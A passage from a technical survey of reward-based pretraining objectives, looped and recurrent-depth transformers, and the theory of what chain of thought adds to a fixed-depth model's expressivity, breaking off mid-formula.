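Zelikman had earlier helped develop STaR, which needs questions with known answers. Zelikman and colleagues extended it to any text. After each token of a passage, their model writes several short thoughts and then predicts the next few true tokens. The reward for a thought *z* is

*r* = log P(next true tokens | text so far, *z*) − log P̄(next true tokens | text so far)

where P̄ is the average probability across the thoughts sampled at that position. REINFORCE makes the better-than-average thoughts more likely. A small extra network mixes predictions made with and without a thought, because the thoughts do more harm than good at first. The model also continues to train on the likelihood of the text itself, so it receives both kinds of signal at once.

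*Quiet-STaR* trained Mistral 7B to write thoughts after every token of web pages rich in mathematics. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, with no training on either task. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts barely improved prediction of the average token and helped mostly with difficult ones. The main baseline was trained on the same text without thoughts, so it matched the data but not the computation. Writing thoughts after every token takes a lot of computation, which *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid by training in stages until the model predicts without writing them.

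### One sentence under three objectives

Suppose a model has reached "fills" in the sentence "The bakery packs 85 rolls in bags of 5, so it fills 17 bags". The true next token is 17. The probabilities in this example are invented.

In plain next-token prediction, suppose the model gives the correct next token, "17", a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and the update directly raises the probability of "17". The same forward pass also produces a loss for each of the other tokens in the sentence. If "bags" has a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

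Under Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model writes several thoughts, each ending in a guess. A guess earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the text that follows and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. RLP ignores the guess and measures how probable the true token has become:

*r* = log P(17 | text so far, thought) − log P̄(17 | text so far)

Here P̄ comes from a copy of the model that predicts without first generating a thought. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the model's own. If they followed the model's weights immediately, the difference would shrink towards zero, and if they never changed, the comparison would become too easy.

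| Thought | Guess | Reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training | P(17) after the thought | Reward in RLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 divided by 5 is 17 | 17 | 1 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| There are 17 fives in 85 | 17 | 1 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| A number should come next | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 85 minus 5 is 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

GRPO turns the rewards in Reinforcement Pre-Training into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. RLP subtracts the group's mean and multiplies by 4/3, a correction for the group of four, which gives +1.48, +1.10, −0.37 and −2.21. RLP therefore penalises a misleading thought much more than an empty one, while Reinforcement Pre-Training penalises both equally. RLP also updates only the tokens of the thoughts, so unlike plain prediction, it never trains the model directly to write 17.

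The three objectives are closely related. If the thought is a hidden variable, the expected reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training is *p*, the total probability of guessing correctly. This objective differs from the likelihood objective by the factor of *p* derived earlier. RLP keeps the logarithm but takes it for each thought before averaging. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward can never exceed the gain in log probability from averaging the probabilities over the thoughts first. In the example, the average reward is 0.27. Averaging the four probabilities first gives 0.41, a gain of 0.72 in log probability over 0.2.

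### What the two methods achieved

Despite its name, Reinforcement Pre-Training was applied late in a model's training. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reward. They used 4,428 competition problems with solutions as their corpus and a smaller model to select the tokens that were hard to predict. Over 1,000 steps, the model generated about 2 million chains of thought to predict roughly 256,000 tokens.

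At the hardest positions in held-out text, the starting model predicted 20.4% of tokens correctly without reasoning and 1.4% when it had to reason first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly with reasoning. After a further round of RLVR, it scored 58.3% on other problems, compared with 52.7% for the starting model.

The team compared this with plain prediction on the same corpus, which lowered the starting model's score on those problems from 51.2% to 10.7%. RLVR then raised it only to 13.0%. This baseline used the same text, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. It is also a poor stand-in for pretraining, because such a large drop probably means that training on the written solutions stopped the model from reasoning at length.

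RLP has much better controls. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, choosing one random token from each document and sampling 16 thoughts for it. They compared it with plain prediction on the same collection of reasoning text, once with the same amount of text and once with roughly the same computation:

| Further training | Input text | Average on mathematics and science tests |
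|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.2% |
| Plain prediction, equal text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Plain prediction, equal estimated computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

The estimate assumes that each sampled token takes as much computation as one token of plain training. The team thinks this favors the baseline, because generating a token takes only about a third of the computation of training on one. But RLP also trains on the thoughts after generating them, so counting both steps would raise the estimate by about a third. This is unlikely to matter much, since 35 times more text had improved plain prediction by only 3 points. RLP also worked on ordinary web pages, where it reached 42.1%.

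Most of RLP's gain disappeared after ordinary post-training. The team applied RLP to a version of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, and compared it with the finished base model, which had trained on 20 trillion. RLP used only 250 million tokens, so the baseline had received considerably more computation. The average scores were 61.3% with RLP and 42.8% without. After identical fine-tuning and RLVR, they were 68.1% and 65.3%. The lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training evidently provided most of the same improvement. On the science tests, averaged over four sampled runs, the model without RLP was ahead, with 66.9% against 64.8%.

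The same team compared the two methods directly, rewarding a similar number of target tokens in each. RLP averaged 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7%. The smaller model in this comparison was a base model, whereas Dong and colleagues had chosen one that could already reason.

### From tokens to sentences

The next token is a narrow target. A thought that leads the model to "seventeen" earns nothing in Reinforcement Pre-Training if the page has "17". Next-segment reasoning avoids this by asking the model to reason and then write a whole sentence. A judge model gives 1 if the sentence has the same meaning as the beginning of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. A second task removes a sentence from the middle of a passage and shows the model the text on both sides. The objective is

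J = average reward for continuing + λ × average reward for filling in

with λ between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues used GRPO with eight outputs per prompt. They drew passages from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, and added selected questions and answers for mathematics.

A base model can't follow the instructions for this task reliably, so it was fine-tuned first. Next-segment reasoning then raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%. RLVR from the same starting point reached 27.6%, and using both reached 29.9%. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 28.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so much of this gain must have come from learning to give a usable answer.

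These comparisons are with the fine-tuned starting model, which had no further pretraining. None is with a model trained by next-token prediction on the same text or with the same amount of computation, so they can't show that a model learns more from a passage through reward than through the token loss. The AIME result is still notable because the training targets came from the passages, and most passages needed no answer key.

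### Successors in 2026

Later methods mostly change when the model starts thinking or how they compare its output with the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) divides mid-training into two phases. In the first, a teacher model inserts thoughts into pretraining text, and the model being trained learns to predict both the original and the inserted tokens. In the second, the model sees the beginning of a passage, writes its own thought and continues the passage, and reinforcement learning favours thoughts that lead to good continuations. With both phases, mid-training includes all the sources and signals in the table.

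*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) picks positions where the next token is uncertain and has the model generate several tokens from each. The reward is the average similarity, position by position, between the model's internal vectors for those tokens and its vectors for the true ones, so a continuation can get partial credit for being close in meaning. *LoopRPT*, a variant for looped models, belongs with the later discussion of rewarding them.

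*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects to rewarding a model for matching the continuation of a pretraining text. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, but many continuations of a web page are equally reasonable, so matching the actual one is only a proxy for good reasoning. For example, "So it fills" could lead to "17", "seventeen" or "all the bags it has". The paper's own method keeps problems with checkable answers. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the related point that the rewards in Reinforcement Pre-Training, RLP and next-segment reasoning all ultimately come from predicting the pretraining text.

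The objection is strongest for exact matching. RLP can reward a thought that makes several good continuations more likely, provided the true one is among them, and a judge that compares meaning would accept "seventeen". Neither can reward a sound continuation that the page's writer didn't choose. But over many pages, useful reasoning should predict text better than useless reasoning, and RLP's gains on separate tests suggest that it often does.

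### Reasoning models as writers of pretraining text

Reward can also influence a base model that was never trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer rewards one model for correct answers, and it learns to check its divisions. The developer then has it write a million worked solutions and adds them to the next model's pretraining corpus. The new model learns the same habit from predicting the tokens in those solutions. It looks like the product of pretraining alone, although reward shaped some of the text it was trained on.

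Some pretraining and mid-training data already includes chains of thought or text generated by reasoning models. Several models generated the synthetic text in the pretraining data of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 among them. The Olmo 3 team included chains of thought in mid-training. *REER-PT* (2026) adds reasoning reconstructed from existing documents to pretraining text, using perplexity as a guide.

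Comparing a base model with its reward-trained version measures only the effect of that round of reward. If the base model's pretraining data included a reasoning model's solutions, some of its coverage may come from rewards given to that other model. This doesn't affect the comparison itself, but it weakens the inference that pretraining on human text taught the base model what it could already solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments avoid this problem because a program generated all their pretraining text.

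### The share of computation spent on reward

The newest evidence on how to divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from the amount of each. As the total budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning tends to rise. Lower pretraining loss predicted better performance after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining data was associated with faster improvement during it. Reinforcement learning brought little gain when it started from weakly pretrained models, much like the unreliable early runs of Bansal and colleagues.

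This is a recommended share for one game, not a record of what any developer used. Zhang, Neubig and Yue had found that the best share for reinforcement learning varied between a fifth and four fifths depending on the difficulty of the problems, but they divided only the computation left after pretraining.

Olmo 3's training schedule from 2025 gives a rough upper limit on reinforcement learning's share of training time for a real model. About 9 of the 56 days, or 16%, came after the base model was finished. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning took some of those 9 days, so reinforcement learning's share was smaller.

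Any estimate of how computation divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on whether one classifies it by training stage or by source. In the RLP run on 170 million tokens, sampled thoughts made up about 97% of the estimated 6 billion tokens of computation. All of that computation counts as pretraining if classified by stage, but nearly all of it counts as reinforcement learning if classified by source.

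### Which criterion to use

Training stage is the right criterion for questions about cost and scheduling, because it shows which model a developer should start from and what has to be repeated if the plan changes. It is a poor guide to where an ability came from, because a "base model" may have been trained only on human writing or also on many solutions generated by reasoning models.

The source of the text matters more for questions about new abilities. A model can learn a method from text it didn't generate, even if it would never have written that text itself, but reward can strengthen a successful output only after the model has sampled it. Determining whether earlier rewards shaped a base model also requires knowing who or what wrote its corpus.

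The signal determines what training pushes the model towards. To test whether reward itself improves reasoning, we need two runs with different signals but the same source of training text. DeepSeekMath came close by comparing rejection sampling with GRPO, because the model wrote its own training text in both cases. Comparing RLVR with fine-tuning on another model's solutions changes both the source and the signal, so it cannot show which one made the difference.

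## How looped and recurrent-depth models work

A looped model can be trained on the same text, at the same stage and with the same signal as an ordinary transformer, but its vectors take a different path through the layers.

### The update rule

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided the network into three parts, and several later teams adopted the arrangement. Two layers called the *prelude* turn the tokens into vectors. Four shared layers, the *recurrent block*, update those vectors repeatedly. Two last layers, the *coda*, convert the final vectors into next-token probabilities. With P, R and C for the three parts, *x* for the tokens and *r* for the number of loops, one forward pass is

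*e* = P(*x*)

*s*₀ = random numbers

*s*ᵢ = R(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *r*

next-token probabilities = C(*s*ᵣ)

Both *e* and *s*ᵢ contain one vector per position. At the start of each loop, the network joins each position's vector in *s*ᵢ to its vector in the prelude's output *e*, and a learned matrix shrinks the double-length result back to normal size. The four looped layers then process it as usual. With 32 loops, the eight distinct layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

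In the bakery problem, *e* represents the question, while *s* might represent 85 after some loops and 17 after a few more. The block receives *e* again at every loop, which researchers call *input injection*, so it can still use the numbers 37, 48 and 5 if an earlier update garbled them in *s*.

Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, has no input injection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, define it by a simpler rule, in which M is the whole stack of layers:

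*h*₀ = the token vectors

*h*ᵢ = M(*h*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *r*

When the question enters only at the start, each loop has to preserve whatever later loops will need. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) instead adds the token vectors *x* to the current state *z*ᵢ₋₁ before every loop, so that *z*ᵢ = F(*x* + *z*ᵢ₋₁). Geiping and colleagues found that adding the vectors worked as well as concatenating them in small models, but not in large ones.

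A single number can illustrate why input injection matters. Suppose each loop halves the current value and adds the input, 10. Starting from 0, the value goes to 10, 15, 17.5 and on towards 20. Starting from 100, it goes to 60, 40, 30 and also approaches 20. The result depends on the input, not the starting value. If the input served only as the starting value, repeated halving would shrink every input towards 0.

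### Training through the loops

A looped model usually trains on the ordinary pretraining loss, computed from its prediction after the last loop, so looping changes the function the model computes but not its training objective. The intermediate vectors have no target values. Backpropagation finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the coda and then through the loops, from last to first. Every loop uses the same weights, so their total gradient is the sum of *r* contributions, one from each loop. Training strengthens a calculation in an early loop if it helps the final prediction.

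Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. This prepares the model to work with whatever number of loops a user later chooses. To limit memory use, they sent gradients back through only the last eight loops. The prelude still learned at every training step, because its output enters those loops too.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) give a formula for training compute in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. Each use of a weight takes about six operations per token if gradients flow through it, and two otherwise. Geiping and colleagues' recurrent block has about 1.5 billion weights. With gradients through all 32 loops, it would take 6 × 32 × 1.5 billion = 288 billion operations per token. With gradients through only eight of them, it takes (6 × 8 +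 2 × 24) × 1.5 billion = 144 billion, half as many.

The next token is still the only target in Ouro's training, but the model predicts it after every loop. Training minimises a weighted average of the losses from these predictions, and the weights come from the model's own estimate of where it should stop.

### From the Universal Transformer to Nanbeige

The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to Raschka, it applied a single layer repeatedly, either a fixed number of times or a number that varied between positions. Later designs mostly repeat a stack of several layers, and they differ considerably in scale:

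| | Geiping and colleagues' model | Ouro 2.6B | Nanbeige4.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 2.6 billion | 4 billion, including 1 billion for embeddings |
| Distinct layers | 8, of which 4 loop | 48, all looped | 22, all looped |
| Loops | Random in training, 32 on average | 4 | 2 |
| Layer applications per token | 132 at 32 loops | 192 | 44 |
| Input injection | Yes | No | No |
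| Training text | 800 billion tokens | 7.7 trillion tokens | 28 trillion tokens |

The order of repetition can vary too. A network with two layers, A and B, can run them as ABAB or AABB. A deeper network can loop all its layers or only the middle ones. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares these options. Looping only the middle layers takes less compute for the same number of loops, because the outer layers run once.

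Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of their model that ran the recurrent block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems and the single-pass version solved 1.8%. Both had the same number of trainable weights and were trained on the same text, so the extra loops helped. But the looped model used 132 layer applications per token, compared with eight for the single-pass version, so the result does not show that looping is a good use of that much computation.

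The benefit of extra loops varied with the task and the length of the prompt. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the finished model came close to its best score after eight loops, while its GSM8K score kept rising with more. On a set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50.

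Ouro provides evidence from a much larger training run. The 1.4-billion-parameter version scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary base model nearly three times its size. It scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 67.4% against 73.2%. The larger Ouro beat Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, by 90.9% to 62.3%, and scored slightly lower on MMLU. But Ouro's mid-training text contained many questions with written chains of thought, and the two model families were trained on different data throughout, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the training data.

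Ouro can run different numbers of loops with the same weights. On MMLU, the smaller base model scored 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. A version of the larger model fine-tuned on chains of thought rose from 3.0% on AIME 2024 with one loop to 70.3% with three, then fell to 64.7% with four. These results show how heavily a model built for four loops depends on them, but they provide little evidence of how well the same layers would do if trained to answer after one loop.

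The same uncertainty applies to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. The looped base model scores 92.7% on GSM8K and 53.3% on GPQA, while its unlooped predecessor of the same size scores 85.9% and 36.2%. But the developers had also enlarged the training corpus and raised its share of mathematics, code and synthetic questions. They stopped at two loops because more loops added little to the scores, slowed training substantially and made it less stable.

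### What 22 layers run twice cost

Nanbeige's 22 layers contain about 3 billion weights. A network with 44 distinct layers of the same size would contain 6 billion. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight each time the network uses it, leaving aside the embeddings and attention's comparisons between positions:

| | 22 layers, once | 22 layers, twice | 44 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|---|
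| Layer applications | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Weights in the layers | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| KV cache entries per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

Looping reduces only the number of weights stored. At two bytes per weight, this saves about 6 gigabytes, which matters on a laptop or phone. Running the model takes as much computation as running 44 distinct layers, and so does training it, because gradients also pass back through all 44 applications.

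The KV cache, which stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens, doesn't shrink either. Layer 1 receives different vectors on its second run, so it produces different results, and both sets must be stored. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that doubling the attention memory in this way made the model impractical for long tasks on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Processing the prompt in chunks let the model handle 2.7 times as much text.

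One remedy is to share a cache between loops, which has worked in some cases. Nanbeige's developers tried it but kept separate caches because sharing one made the model perform worse. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needed all four caches while reading a prompt. While writing an answer, it could keep only the last loop's cache and still score 78.9% on GSM8K, but keeping only the first loop's cache cut the score to 18.7%.

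The two networks are not equivalent even though they use the same amount of computation, as *Looped GPT-BERT* also cautions. Layer 23 of the 44-layer network can do something different from layer 1, whereas the looped network must reuse layer 1 at that point. The 44-layer network also has more room for facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, the models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. By that measure, 44 distinct layers could hold twice as much knowledge as 22 layers run twice.

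Many designs loop only the middle layers, which saves somewhat fewer weights than looping every layer. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), one configuration runs seven middle layers twice, with one unlooped layer before them and one after. It applies a layer 16 times but stores only 9 layers, which have 56.3% of the weights of 16 distinct layers.

### When to stop looping

A model that loops a fixed number of times does the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens. With an optional halting mechanism, the Universal Transformer instead computes a halting probability for each position after each step, and stops updating a position once the sum of its probabilities exceeds a threshold. Mixture-of-Recursions, a more recent design, uses a small learned router that sets the number of loops for each token.

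Geiping and colleagues' model can stop looping early without extra training. After each loop, the software computes the KL divergence between the current next-token probabilities and those from the previous loop, and stops when it falls below 0.0005. The model took about 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on school mathematics. On a conversation test scored out of 10, stopping early lowered its score only from 5.63 to 5.56. A later token may need cached results from loops that an earlier token skipped, so attention uses the deepest results available for the earlier token.

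Ouro has a learned *exit gate*, a small addition to the network. After each loop, the gate estimates the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. Suppose it gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The probability of stopping after loop 1 is then 0.1. For loop 2 it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for loop 3 it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. The remaining 0.18 goes to loop 4. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total of these probabilities reaches it. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the model after loop 2, where the total is 0.55, and a threshold of 0.8 would stop it after loop 3, where the total is 0.82.

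Without correction, such a gate tends to favour the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so they get more weight in the loss, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues added a term to the loss that encourages the gate to spread probability over several loops. In a separate stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only if another loop would noticeably reduce the loss on that token. Ouro then scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with all four. A simpler rule, which stops when the vectors barely change between loops, came within one or two points.

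These savings depend on the software. Raschka notes that Ouro's released code runs all four loops before selecting which loop's output to use, so an early exit saves no computation there.

### Instability

Running the same layers repeatedly magnifies small faults. Geiping and colleagues' first large run stalled because each loop made the vectors at different positions more alike, until the model produced the same vector for every token in the text. The second run recovered from that problem but learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were no better with 32 loops than with 1. The third run succeeded with a learned matrix to combine the state and the input, more frequent rescaling of the vectors and a much lower learning rate. Neither problem had appeared in small models.

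Zhu and colleagues began with 24 layers run eight times, and saw sudden jumps in the loss. They suspected that gradients were compounding as they passed back through so many loops, so they reduced the number of loops to four. For the larger Ouro, they also duplicated every layer, giving 48 layers run four times. This makes 192 layer applications, the same as the original setup, but repeats each set of weights half as often.

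Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a partial explanation of why some designs are stable. They write one loop as

*s*ᵢ = A*s*ᵢ₋₁ + B*e* + a nonlinear remainder

where A and B are matrices. In the example with a single number, halving played the part of A. For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the remainder is ignored, the state can settle only when this is below 1. Without input injection, A simply carries the old vectors forward unchanged and the radius is exactly 1. In three converted models with input injection, the team measured values between 0.45 and 0.52. The analysis doesn't apply directly to Ouro or to Geiping and colleagues' model, which rescale the state as they go.

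To test the explanation, Blayney and colleagues trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter model with up to 16 loops, varying mainly this radius. The model with a radius of 0.25 remained stable when it ran for more than 16 loops, but with a radius of 1, the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse. This is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more loops than it trained with, although a stable model may not gain anything from the extra loops.

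### Turning an ordinary model into a looped one

A developer can also add loops to an existing model. This is possible because each layer in a transformer adds its result to the vectors it receives, so all layers work with similar kinds of vectors, and a later layer's output can serve as an earlier layer's input.

McLeish and colleagues converted three ordinary models, each with about 1 billion parameters, into looped models. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, they used the first four as the prelude, discarded the next six, looped the following eight and kept the last four as the coda. They added a matrix for input injection and continued training on the token loss. Gradually raising the average number of loops during training saved a lot of computation without harming the result.

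Removing six layers damaged the model's general language ability, so the team trained it on 26 billion tokens of educational web pages before moving to a mixture that included mathematics. The first phase, called "healing," raised its score on a set of science questions by 5 points. The converted model then solved 51.2% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops and 26.5% with one. The original TinyLlama solved 45.2% after the same further training.

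McLeish and colleagues had removed text written by reward-trained reasoning models from the mixture, so the advantage did not come from rewards that had shaped the data. It did require more computation, because 32 loops mean 264 layer applications per token, compared with 22 in the original. In separate runs on mathematical text, the converted models also scored higher than the originals at equal training computation, which is stronger evidence for the method.

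Nanbeige's developers, by contrast, found that training with loops from the start worked significantly better than conversion. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. McLeish and colleagues trained a model converted from Llama and a randomly initialised one for 120 billion tokens each. The converted model was well ahead throughout, but the gap was closing, and they estimated that the other model would catch up after at least 950 billion tokens. Conversion looks better for short training runs, while starting from scratch may be better for runs of many trillions of tokens.

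### Inside the loops

Looping might let a network perform a new reasoning step on each loop, or it might only refine the same estimate. Blayney and colleagues examined the internal vectors of four looped models while they processed GSM8K problems. In three of them, including Geiping and colleagues' model, the vector at each layer quickly approached its own *fixed point*, a vector that no longer changes from one loop to the next. The vectors still changed between layers, so the models repeated the same cycle of vectors on each loop. The attention patterns settled as well.

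Ouro's vectors kept drifting, which fits its declining scores beyond four loops. One likely cause is its lack of input injection, but in tests on untrained networks, Ouro's way of rescaling vectors was unstable even with input injection.

Earlier research found that layers in an ordinary transformer work in stages. Early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers build up a representation of the meaning, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through all these stages in every loop. Ouro does this without being designed to, and in later loops its early layers turn the vectors from a near-finished prediction back into a more general form. In the converted Llama model, the prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

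Repeating the same cycle of stages can support useful reasoning, because the same operations can act on new intermediate results. In Geiping and colleagues' model, the vectors became steadily more useful for answering questions over about the first ten loops and then stopped improving. Once the state reaches a fixed point, another loop cannot add a new step. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether reaching a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

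### Three kinds of recurrence

People use "recurrence" for three processes that differ in what the network feeds back and when.

The most familiar channel is rereading written tokens, which every language model does, but it is narrow. A token from GLM-5's vocabulary can convey at most about 17 bits, while the vector it is computed from contains thousands of numbers. Attention also lets the model read its cache, but each layer can read only the entries from its own depth. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a result computed at layer 40 is available only to layers above 40 at later positions, and can't return to the bottom of the stack unless the model writes it out as tokens.

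Looping over depth, as in Ouro and Nanbeige, happens within a single token, before the model has chosen the next one.

A model can also pass a vector from one token to the next. Coconut, an earlier method, puts the last layer's vector where the next token would go, so the model takes some steps without choosing a word. The full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, still chooses a word at every step and combines it with the vector:

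input at position *t* = W*h*ₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(G*e*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the last layer's vector from the previous position, *e*ₜ is the vector for the token just written, and W and G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in G*e*ₜ into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number, so the token controls how much of each part of the vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per generated token and gives later steps more information without adding layers to a forward pass.

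Training is harder because the input at each position now depends on the finished output of the previous position, and processing positions one at a time would be far too slow. Wang and colleagues instead ran the whole text through the network once, shifted the resulting vectors one position to the right, combined them with the tokens and ran the network again. About three quarters of the training used only the ordinary single pass. When the rest used two passes, the model became unstable over long outputs, but using three passes for 3% of training batches fixed this.

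The 1-billion-parameter models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. But 75% of batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, an average of 1.28 passes per token, so the extra passes offset part of the benefit of training on fewer tokens.

Two later designs change this connection. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) adds a rescaled copy of the previous vector to the token's vector instead of using the token as a gate. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes on the results of individual steps within the previous position's layers.

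Geiping and colleagues built a model that can use all three kinds of recurrence. It writes ordinary text and loops over depth for each token. They also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final vector instead of from random numbers. The model had not been trained to do this, but it needed one or two fewer loops to settle.

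## How extra tokens and extra loops differ as computation

Writing more tokens and running more loops both give a model more computation before it answers, but they add very different amounts of *serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each layer counts as one step, an ordinary 100-layer model can carry out at most 100 steps in a row before it emits a token. Looping all its layers twice raises the limit to 200. Writing 1,000 tokens without looping raises it to about 100,000, because the software feeds each sampled token back in at the first layer, and the next forward pass can add up to 100 steps that depend on it.

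Attention to stored vectors does not lengthen the chain of steps in this way. Each layer reads only what the layer below it produced at earlier positions, so a chain can cross many positions but still pass through each layer only once. In a 100-layer model, a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires a million layer applications, but no chain is longer than 100. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that only written text carries information from a transformer's later layers back to its earlier ones.

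The text also has to depend on what the model has computed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why, in an older experiment, models that wrote only dots before answering did no better than models that answered directly. A thousand dots give the model 1,000 more positions to compute at, but every dot is the same, so none brings a result back to the first layer.

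### Following 1,024 pointers

Some long chains have shortcuts. Suppose a list has 1,024 entries, each containing the number of another entry, and the task is to start at entry 1 and follow the pointers 1,024 times. A model that writes down each entry it reaches, looking up one pointer per token, takes 1,024 steps.

A loop can use repeated doubling instead. At the start, each position stores the entry one jump away. In each round, every position looks up the entry it has stored and copies the value stored there, which doubles the number of jumps it covers. Suppose entry 1 points to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 3. After one round, position 1 stores 2 and position 2 stores 3, each two jumps away. In the second round, position 1 looks up position 2 and stores 3, which is four jumps away. After 10 rounds, it stores the entry 2¹⁰ = 1,024 jumps away.

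Doubling takes 10,240 lookups instead of 1,024, but the network does all the lookups in a round at the same time. It also needs extra positions, because a language model's attention can only read earlier positions, so position 1 can't read entries that come later in the list. Ten blocks of 1,024 blank positions after the list, one block for each round, would solve this.

An ordinary network with 100 layers is also deep enough for 10 rounds of doubling. A loop has the advantage of reusing the same weights in every round, so 20 loops could follow a million pointers without new parameters. But not every task has such a shortcut. Suppose a model has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large number, and repeat this 1,024 times. Researchers believe that, in general, nobody can skip ahead in this calculation, so a loop that does one squaring per round would need 1,024 rounds.

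### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study how a network's *expressivity*, meaning what it could compute with the best possible weights, changes with the input length *n*. Their basic result is that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems suited to a shallow, highly parallel computer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that all these problems belong to a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with *n*. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as *n* grows and that the network stores each number with about log *n* bits. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers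 practical to train at scale, and expect other highly parallel architectures to have the same limit.

Two tasks that matter for reasoning probably lie outside TC⁰. One is keeping track of a changing state, such as the order of five cups after *n* shuffles, which theorists call recognising a *regular language* (a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check). The other is *graph connectivity*, which means deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point to another. Both claims rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other complexity classes.

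Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for networks that store each value in a constant number of bits. These networks cannot use MAJORITY gates, so on long enough inputs they can't tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

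### What written steps add

With enough written steps, the same fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the relation as

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

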